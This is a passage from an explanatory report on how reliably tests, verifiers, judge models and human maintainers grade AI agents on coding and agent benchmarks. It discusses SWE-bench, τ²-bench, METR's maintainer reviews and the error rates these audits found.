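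Two models from different companies first judged every run from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

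| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Agent had done the task | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the answer check marked the list wrong. In AssistantBench, which uses the live internet, an agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task required an agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

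WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no detected errors. But with only 24 runs, its true error rate among failures could be above 10%.

On the 104 runs that both models and both groups of people judged, reviewers' estimates of how often the benchmarks' verdicts were wrong ranged from 7.7% (one of the models) to 20.2% (one of the groups). Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10, so auditors who had only text records would have overestimated the benchmarks' accuracy.

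These percentages are shares of the failed runs, so they don't directly give the share of correct work that a verifier rejects. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, all correctly, and 10.7% of its 60 failures are really successes, the overall rate Dong and colleagues found. The agent then did about 46 tasks correctly, and the verifier accepted about 86% of them.

### Tools that do not do what their documentation says

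Agents in a simulated environment learn what a tool does from its documentation, and verifiers often depend on the changes the tool makes. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether 34 tools in four benchmarks behaved as documented. For most tools, they wrote conditions based on the documentation, called the tool, and compared the environment's records before and after the call. For the medical benchmark described below, they read the code instead. They confirmed seven defects, at least one in each benchmark.

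One bug is in the phone-company part of τ²-bench. A tool that adds mobile data to a customer's line is supposed to work only if the line is active, but that check was disabled in the code. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

For 1,135 of the 2,285 phone-company tasks, the verifier reads records that this defect could affect. The defect matters only if an agent adds data to an inactive line, which none of the reference solutions does, so the researchers constructed 1,120 sequences of actions that do. The verifier passed all of them when the tool was faulty and failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. The defect can therefore reverse a verdict, but nobody knows how often agents run into it.

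Another defect in the airline part of τ²-bench is that cancelling a booking does not make its seats available again. The verifier builds the expected database by running the reference solution through the same tool, so the fault becomes part of the expected result, as with the imagined refund function that returned $6 instead of $60. The seats stay occupied in both databases, and the agent's database can still match the expected one.

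The most serious case is in MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, the tool replies that it has carried out the request, but it changes nothing. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent sees only the reply. The verifier then uses the reply as evidence that the agent made the change. Success rates on these tasks ranged from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These rates measure how often a model sent a request with the right content, not whether it could get a record changed.

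Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 tools that change the environment in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and found that at least 5 did not match their documentation. One marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in listings where it should no longer appear. The true number may be higher, since the researchers' checking program missed 33 of the 44 faults they planted in real tools to test it, usually because none of its test calls triggered the fault. They found most of the seven original defects by reading the code and used the program mainly to confirm them.

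### How the choice of tasks affects the findings

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 10 have tests that are too strict and 10 have tests that are too lenient. An agent fails 40 tasks, including 9 of the strict ones and 1 of the lenient ones. Auditors who examine only the failed tasks will find faulty tests in 10 of the 40, or 25%, and 9 of those 10 will be too strict. In the whole benchmark, 20% of tasks have faulty tests, and half of those are too strict.

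OpenAI's first audit and the one by Dong and colleagues both started from failures, so they were bound to find mainly tests that reject correct work and tasks that no one could do. Dong and colleagues say their sample can't reveal tests that accept incorrect work. An audit that started from successes would have the opposite bias.

A random sample avoids both biases. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post written the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. According to the post, the most common fault was lenient tests. One task requires a forum to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The post's author suspects that the benchmark's builders accepted any code change that touched a test, even if the programmers had only adapted old tests to the new code.

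The same post describes a task from the flipt project, whose programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". Code passes the tests only if it repeats this mistake, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Running the tests on the reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reference solution contains the mistake too.

Studies of passing code also find false acceptances in the original SWE-bench family. One cause, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), is that the benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed, so an agent can break a feature tested in another file and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a finding that an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were incorrect. Reviews by the projects' maintainers and re-grading with a second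 verifier check passing work more thoroughly.

Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks before regrading agents on the benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

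Auditors could avoid selecting tasks by examining every one, but few groups can afford to have people do this. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, 14.1% of programming tasks and 20.6% of tasks that involve agents or tools. It flagged both the pyreverse and the SymPy tasks without using OpenAI's post.

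A model's reports still need checking. Wang and colleagues compared an earlier model's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired. The model found 14 of them and came close on 3 more, but only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of the repairs. Some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed, and others were false alarms. On two scientific benchmarks, between 40% and 50% of its findings clearly matched known faults. The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

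Human reviewers also miss defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another automated auditor, BenchGuard, which found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench after experts had reviewed it. The benchmark's builders confirmed all 12, some of which had made tasks unsolvable.

When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise either if the flagged tasks were impossible or if the auditor tended to flag tasks that were hard but fair. Researchers could tell which by repairing the flagged tasks and rerunning the same agents on them. This would also keep the tasks in the benchmark, whereas removing them filters it a second time.

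## Re-grading the same submissions with a different verifier

Researchers can measure how often a test gives a wrong verdict by regrading agents' existing submissions with a different verifier, then comparing both sets of verdicts with an independent judgment of each submission. An audit can show that a test is faulty without showing how often its verdicts are wrong.

Suppose ten agents have attempted the chess club task. Six wrote a correct list, but only two of them put the names in alphabetical order. The exact-match test passes two agents and the names test passes six. Both tests grade the same lists, so the difference must come from the tests. If the researchers ran the agents again instead, the scores could also change by chance. When Lu and colleagues ran each agent three times on each task in their public benchmark, 22.8% of these sets of three runs included both passes and failures.

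The independent judgment is needed because a disagreement between two tests doesn't show which one is right.

### Tests before and after refinement

Lu and colleagues used this design to evaluate SessionFarmer's test refinement, which relies on faulty variants and a blind solver. They chose 30 tasks whose tests had changed during refinement. For each task, they graded three attempts by GPT-5.5 and three by GPT-5.6 Terra, using both the first and final versions of the tests. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the attempts. Excluding three uncertain cases for each of the two tested models left 87 labeled attempts per model.

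The published percentages imply that 50 of Terra's 87 attempts were correct and 37 were incorrect.

| Terra's attempts | First version of the tests | Refined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts rejected | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Incorrect attempts accepted | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 9 of 37 (24.3%) |
| All attempts accepted | 19 of 87 (21.8%) | 42 of 87 (48.3%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.9% | 70.8% |

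The refined tests accepted 23 more attempts, a net gain of 17 correct ones and 6 incorrect ones. GPT-5.5's results changed in the same way. False rejection fell from 80.9% to 48.9% and false acceptance rose from 12.5% to 30.0%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: correct attempts that the verifier accepts (t) and incorrect attempts that it rejects (1 − f). For the first version of the tests it is

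½ × (0.320 + 0.919) ≈ 0.62,

and for the refined tests it is

½ × (0.660 + 0.757) ≈ 0.71.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can make a useless verifier look good. If 80% of attempts are incorrect, a verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Averaging the two shares gives both kinds of error equal weight, which doesn't suit every use. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that an agent loses credit when a correct attempt is rejected, while false acceptances limit the gain from repeated sampling. Someone who runs Terra until an attempt passes wants that attempt to be correct. By this standard the first tests were slightly better: 16 of the 19 attempts they accepted were correct (84%), compared with 33 of 42 for the refined tests (79%).

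The refined tests also doubled Terra's lead over GPT-5.5. Terra had 50 attempts labeled correct and GPT-5.5 had 47, but the tests accepted 42 and 36. Terra belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the tests, so it may be more likely to make the choices the tests require. With so few attempts, though, the difference could also be chance.

### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

Lu and colleagues also had labels for Terra's attempts on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, with 150 attempts across 50 tasks from each. Software engineers wrote DeepSWE's tasks and verifiers from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training. The last row of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

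| Terra's attempts | SessionFarmer, refined tests | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts rejected | 34.0% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Incorrect attempts accepted | 24.3% | 40.0% | 19.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.8% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| Attempts that passed | 48.3% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| Attempts labeled correct | 57.5% | 53.3% | 12.0% |

SWE-bench Pro has the lowest balanced accuracy of the three, but its score is almost exactly right because its errors nearly cancel out. Its tests accepted 28 incorrect attempts and rejected 26 correct ones, which together make up over a third of the verdicts. The score might be less accurate for an agent that fails more often or in different ways.

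DeepSWE has the highest balanced accuracy, but its score is more than double the labeled success rate. Only 18 of the 150 attempts were correct, so even a fairly low false acceptance rate produced 26 wrong passes, compared with 13 right ones. On a hard benchmark, a pass is good evidence of correct work only if the tests have a very low false acceptance rate.

### How far to trust these rates

All of these figures depend on GPT-6 Astra's labels, and Lu and colleagues report no comparison of the labels with human judgments. Even random labeling mistakes could make a flawless verifier look faulty. If half of the attempts are correct and GPT-6 Astra mislabels a tenth of each half, the verifier would appear to reject 10% of correct work and accept 10% of incorrect work. For DeepSWE, if GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half of the 26 disputed passes, the true success rate would be about 21% instead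 of 12%.

Shared mistakes could have the opposite effect. Refinement brings the tests closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of the task, and the labels reflect another OpenAI model's interpretation. If both interpretations contain the same error, the refined tests will look better than they are. The refined tests accepted more than twice as many of the same attempts as the original tests did, and this result doesn't depend on the labels.

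The size of the improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. The 30 revised tasks are an eighth of the benchmark. Refinement can't have improved tests it didn't change, so the average gain over all 242 tasks is probably smaller.

Nine of the 30 first versions also failed at least one basic check, for example by rejecting the reference solution or giving different results on repeated runs. Builders who used only the ordinary trials would have repaired or dropped these tests anyway. Part of the gain may therefore come from those trials rather than from the variants and blind solvers that SessionFarmer adds.

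The samples are also small. With 50 correct attempts, a false rejection rate of 34% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because three attempts at the same task tend to pass or fail together.

### Adding tests to catch wrong work

Other researchers have re-graded submissions after adding tests to existing benchmarks. *UTBoost* describes a function in the plotting library seaborn that was supposed to handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both x and y, so one agent's code passed even though it stopped with an error when only x had a gap.

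In this method, a language model writes additional tests, and the system runs them on both the reference solution and the agent's code. If the results differ, two of the researchers review the case by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. The added tests rejected 92 of the 584 solutions to these tasks that the original tests had accepted (15.7%). In SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 SWE-bench tasks, the added tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted solutions to 23 such tasks (28.4%). These percentages cover only the affected tasks, so the shares for the whole benchmarks are lower.

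Some wrong passes came from the program that reads the test results. It could treat a comment as a test name, for instance when a log entry ran over two lines. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong passes in SWE-bench Verified, and the two corrections together exposed 169.

The corrections also changed 18 of 44 rankings on SWE-bench Lite, a larger share than on SWE-bench Verified. Amazon's agent, which had led SWE-bench Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with an agent called devlo, which had started at 54.2%.

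Yu and colleagues later found many more wrong passes. Of 11,041 accepted solutions from 30 leading agents, their tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), while *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105. But 501 of the 2,184 rejections come from the 53 tasks where the new tests at first depended on details of the reference solution, so the total depends partly on how well the researchers repaired those tests.

A verifier's rejection of a solution can also be debatable. In one Django task, the code has to pass a database password to another program. The reference solution first converts the password to text, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text. A new test uses other values, such as numbers, and 25 previously accepted solutions fail it. Yu and colleagues count them as incorrect because the function that starts the other program requires text. Someone could reasonably object that the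 issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords.

Both studies re-graded only solutions that had already passed.

### Loosening tests to admit correct work

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) re-graded solutions that had failed SWE-bench Verified. Two judge models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks, and both flagged 117 tasks whose tests they judged would reject some reasonable solution. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests where it also found them too strict. Of 2,186 solutions from 30 leading agents that had failed only the tests for the requested change, 1,331 (61%) passed on re-grading.

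One of these tasks asks the agent to restore a web form's limit on username length. The original test requires the code to store the limit as the number 255. One agent failed because it stored the limit as the text "255", even though this produces the same web page. When the test checked the page instead, 22 of 23 solutions that had failed the original test passed.

Looser tests accept more solutions even if the original tests were fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On these tasks, 120 of 417 failed solutions (29%) then passed, and 96 of the 120 came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few solutions from each of the five and found that, in four of the tasks, the solutions fixed the reported problem but missed a related case that the original test had covered. Some of the 1,331 new passes are probably wrong for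 similar reasons, so they treat the resulting gains in agents' scores as upper bounds.

Five submissions have published scores under the original, stricter and looser tests.

| Submission | Original tests | Stricter tests | Looser tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
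| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% |

The five original scores are within 2.4 points of each other, but changing the tests moves each one by 7 to 17 points. Rovo Dev ranks last under the stricter tests and second under the looser ones.

The two sets of changes are compatible because they cover different solutions, those that had passed and those that had failed. If every changed verdict were right, TRAE would lose 83 tasks and gain 45, for a score of 71.2%. Some of the stricter tests probably reject correct work and some of the looser ones accept incorrect work, so TRAE's true score could be higher or lower.

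### Different tests that pass the same trials

A strict test and a lenient one can both pass the usual admission trials, like the chess club's exact-match and names tests. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, used to save its data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. A user asked for it to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test instead requires the cache folder that the human programmer chose, and all 30 agents failed it. All 30 passed a loosened test that accepts almost any full path containing the word "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which doesn't follow from the request.

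Both versions accept the reference solution and reject the old code, so the trials can't distinguish a test that every agent failed from one that every agent passed.

The forced loosening shows the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 79 tasks whose tests neither judge had flagged, 76 ended up with weakened tests that passed all the researchers' checks. The checks rejected the weakened tests for only two tasks, and the model declined to change the tests for the remaining one. Faulty variants like SessionFarmer's would catch some weakened tests, but only if somebody had thought of the relevant fault.

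A reference solution is more useful for finding overly strict tests if whoever writes the tests hasn't seen it. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents write the tests and the solution without seeing each other's work. When its developers used the system to write new tests for a sample of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, the official solutions passed on 91% of them. On the other 9%, the new tests may have been too strict, or the official solution may have been wrong. Like the ordinary reference trial, this check can't find lenient tests, because the official solutions would also pass tests that accept everything.

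*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 verifier defects in a single benchmark, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They may have found fewer false acceptances partly because a wrong pass seldom looks suspicious enough to investigate. The researchers recommend investigating the benchmark when several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer. The programs could still be wrong, because models can make the same mistake independently.

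## Passing the verifier compared with the judgement of people who do the work

The chess club's secretary needs only the finished list of names and may never look at the program that produced it. But in a shared project, other programmers will have to read the code, change it and build on it. In an open-source project, the programmers who decide which changes to accept are called maintainers. They check whether a change works, how clearly it is written and whether it suits the rest of the project. Tests check little beyond whether the change works, so maintainers may reject a change that passes every test.

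### Maintainers' reviews of 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's grading with maintainers' judgements. It recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Models pass those 95 tasks at about the same rate as the full set, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

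The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from these models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other proposed change, and either accepted it or asked for changes. They gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated the patch's progress towards an acceptable one. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, but some may have guessed, because the human patches are in the projects' history and AI-written code often has recognisable patterns. Each maintainer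 saw several patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

The projects' usual automatic checks couldn't run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the reviews more generous to the agents than real ones would have been.

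### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, or about 68%, though the projects had originally accepted them all. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, and perhaps with their own past decisions. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

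Let g be the average share of tasks on which a model's patch passes the tests, and m the average share on which maintainers accept it. METR counts a patch that fails the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In percentage points, it reports that

g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so m is about 23% and g about 58%.

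| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

By these figures, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjustment is a special case of the correction for an imperfect verifier, s = (q − f) / (t − f), that treats the maintainers as the verifier. It assumes that they accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them (t = 0.68), and no bad ones (f = 0). If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the models' adjusted rate would be about 22% instead of 33%, and the gap would be wider. If they recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, 0.68 would be too high and the true gap would be narrower.

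METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 patches, that rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, which by itself would allow a gap of anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were about 39%, which is hard to reconcile with 32 acceptances out of 47.

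Reviewers' objections to minor details don't seem to explain the gap either. METR tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, or fixed it and broke something else. The tests should have rejected these. Maintainers also rejected patches for code quality, for instance because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, though such a patch may do everything the issue asks. Whether the tests should have rejected it too depends on whether the task is to fix the fault or to produce a change the project can use. The 24 points therefore include both test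 errors and rejections based on criteria the tests don't cover.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 reviewed patches that passed the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from the newer model that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many of the tasks where it improved, it went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, with passing patches rising only to 63. Test scores therefore improved clearly with Opus 4 and barely with Sonnet 4.5, while the maintainers saw roughly the opposite. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches but was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

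Whether the gap is growing is less clear, and METR considers the trend only suggestive. The test score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The trend also varied by project, with the gap widening by over 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest and narrowing by 12 for scikit-learn.

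The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may partly reflect that person's standards.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

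### One attempt without feedback

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study isn't a fair contest between agents and people, because the agents had one attempt and no comments, while human programmers usually get comments on a proposed change and revise it, often more than once. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems, since a model may be able to follow a project's conventions but not do so unless told to.

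The study also used a single benchmark and a single agent program, and its newest model is over a year old. Current models may do better or worse by the maintainers' standards. Those standards may also change if agents write and review more of the code that people now have to read.

These limits affect what we can infer from the gap about the models more than what we can infer about the score. Taking a 60% score to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of issues without further help is too optimistic, even if a second attempt would have satisfied the maintainers.

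### An earlier review of larger tasks

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, reports a smaller study with longer tasks. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each issue had taken the human programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. One called for a function that cuts text at given positions without splitting an emoji made up of several characters. The programmers' changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 study.

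An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge, though only four had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
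| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Faulty formatting or type labels | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main function, the problems were about as common among patches that passed the tests as among those that failed. Passing the tests therefore seems to indicate little about the quality of documentation or formatting, though four patches are too few to be sure. Every patch had at least three of the five problems. If METR had overlooked missing tests, as the maintainers did in the later study, each patch would still have had at least two.

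The rejection of all four patches here is compatible with the later study, in which maintainers accepted 39% of test-passing patches. If the true acceptance rate had been 39% here as well, there would still be about a 14% chance that reviewers would reject all four. The two results therefore don't show that the gap is wider for larger tasks. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, who knew that an agent had written the patches.

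The rejected patches still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, but they give a better idea of an agent's value than the test result or the reviewers' decision alone, since such a patch counts as finished if judged by the tests and as a failure if judged by the reviewers.

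METR chose only issues for which the human programmer had written tests. A lot of programming work has no tests, and METR suspects that issues with many tests may be more clearly defined than most. The study can therefore show what tests miss on tasks that have them, but not how well the agent would do on tasks without tests.

### One issue in 27

In the March 2026 study, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found serious faults in 82 of 138 tasks, mostly tests that could reject correct solutions.

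OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, which made unfair tests more likely to appear in its sample, whereas METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. METR did not choose them at random, so the 3.7% may not apply to failed patches in general. The figure is also very uncertain, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI's engineers also judged whether a task's tests would unfairly reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway, or may work but be too badly written to merge, and neither would count in METR's figure.

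Suppose that 9 of the 27 issues, a third, had unfair tests, that the agents' patches for half of those 9 worked, and that maintainers accepted 40% of the working patches. METR would then expect to find about two acceptable patches, so finding only one would not be surprising.

OpenAI's audit weakens one of METR's reasons for assuming that failed patches are unacceptable, which was that developers had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole gap. About 42% of the patches failed the tests, and for the adjusted acceptance rate to match the test score, maintainers would have to accept roughly 39% of those, about the same rate as for the patches that passed. METR recalculated its results using the 3.7% rate, and they changed little.

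### A judge model as the code reviewer

Maintainers have limited time, so some benchmarks use a judge model to review code quality. In SessionFarmer, Lu and colleagues require an agent's patch to pass both the tests and the quality review that they had already applied to the finished code behind each task.

The judge model scores a patch three times, independently, on clarity, design and fit with the project. Each aspect gets 0 for a defect serious enough to block a merge, 1 for acceptable work or 2 for clearly good work. The patch passes if the median of the three totals is at least 3 and no aspect gets a 0 more than once. Suppose clarity and design get 2 every time, but fit with the project gets 0, 0 and 1. The totals are 4, 4 and 5, so the median is above the minimum, but the patch fails because the judge found a blocking defect in fit twice.

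On the public benchmark, 2,423 attempts passed the tests and the quality review rejected 50 of them (2.1%). Lu and colleagues also built 56 tasks from a company's large internal project. There, 103 attempts passed the tests and the review rejected 13 (12.6%). They attribute the higher rate to the internal project's stricter structure and conventions.

The difference depends heavily on one agent program, OpenCode. All the attempts on the company's tasks used GPT-5.6 Terra in one of three programs. With OpenCode, the review rejected 10 of the 36 attempts that passed the tests. With the other two programs, it rejected 3 of 67, or about 4%. On the public tasks, the review rejected only about 2% of Terra's test-passing attempts, and OpenCode did not stand out. The company's conventions may matter mostly when an agent program does little to make the model follow them, but 13 rejections from a single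 project are not enough to establish this.

Both rates are far below the roughly 61% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. Much of the difference comes from what each review covers. The judge model relies on the tests to show whether the code works, while the maintainers also rejected patches that didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Lu and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore missing tests, unrelated extra changes and any robustness beyond what the task requires. The models tested are also newer and may write better code.

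The judge model may also be more lenient than the maintainers. It rejected 11% of the finished code that programmers had saved, whereas METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. The comparison is loose because the projects were different and agents had helped write much of the code the judge reviewed. A direct test would have maintainers and the judge model review the same patches.

One of the rejected patches shows that a program could check some of what the tests miss. GPT-5.5 redesigned a website's home page, and its code passed all the tests. But it put certain closing brackets on a new line, while the project's settings required them on the same line. The judge gave the patch 0 for fit with the project all three times. An ordinary formatting program can detect this fault and usually correct it. Builders who want scores closer to a maintainer's view could run the project's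 own formatting checks alongside the tests before turning to a judge model.

### What the original developers checked

Lu and colleagues also asked four of the company's engineers to review tasks made from their own code. Two engineers reviewed each of 28 tasks chosen at random from the 56. They accepted SessionFarmer's start and end points for the piece of work in 94.6% of reviews, and its choice of conversations in 96.4%. Both reviewers accepted these for 25 of the 28 tasks.

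Four reviews stopped early because the engineer disagreed with one of these choices. In the other 52, the engineers accepted every task description and called 84.6% of them an exact match for the original work. They also approved at least 97% of the criteria for each of the three aspects of quality.

The audit is good evidence that the tasks resemble work the engineers had done, which the usual trials can't establish. But the engineers reviewed the criteria, not how the judge model applied them. Two people can agree that code should avoid duplicated logic and still disagree about whether a particular patch has too much of it. So the audit doesn't show that the engineers would have rejected the same 13 attempts or accepted the other 90.

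### How well programs can predict what people prefer

Judge models need written criteria, but people may be unable to put all their standards into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be captured by programs and written criteria. They collected decisions people had already made in seven fields, such as which pull requests (code changes submitted for review) a project's maintainers had merged.

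For each kind of decision, they built three predictors. The first used only programs, which for pull requests included running the tests and checking whether any that had passed now failed. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each item. Typical criteria were whether the description explains what changed and why, and whether the change has a single purpose. The third added a model trained on the texts and the decisions, which could pick up patterns nobody had described.

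The researchers scored each predictor by the chance that it would give a higher rank to a randomly chosen item that people had preferred than to one they hadn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. For pull requests, they tested on projects that the predictors hadn't seen in training. Some projects merge nearly everything and others very little, and in one version of the data, predicting from a project's merge rate alone scored 0.706.

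The table gives the results for pull requests and for three kinds of decision on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

| Decision | Programs only | With written criteria | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers merged the pull request | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 |
| The person who asked accepted the answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 |
| The answer won a bounty, a reward for a good answer | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
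| Readers voted for the answer | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 |

To compare the columns, Spangher and colleagues subtract 0.5, the score for guessing, from each score and treat the best predictor's result as everything that can be predicted. For accepted answers, the programs account for 0.139 of 0.264, or 53%. Adding the written criteria raises this to 88%, and only the trained model captures the remaining 12%. For pull requests, the programs account for 26%, and adding the criteria raises this to 72%, leaving 28%.

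The 28% is provisional because the trained model for pull requests was of a different type from the others and could read only part of most changes. The researchers plan to train another. The remainder is between 8% and 12% for the three kinds of Stack Overflow decision. Spangher and colleagues assembled their criteria automatically, and these remainders could shrink if experts wrote the criteria instead.

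Maintainers were only slightly more likely to reject a pull request if it broke a test. Only 1.8% of pull requests made a previously passing test fail, and maintainers rejected 19.4% of those, compared with 15.4% of all pull requests. One likely reason is that programmers usually run the tests before they submit a change, so most pull requests already pass and maintainers have to judge them on other grounds.

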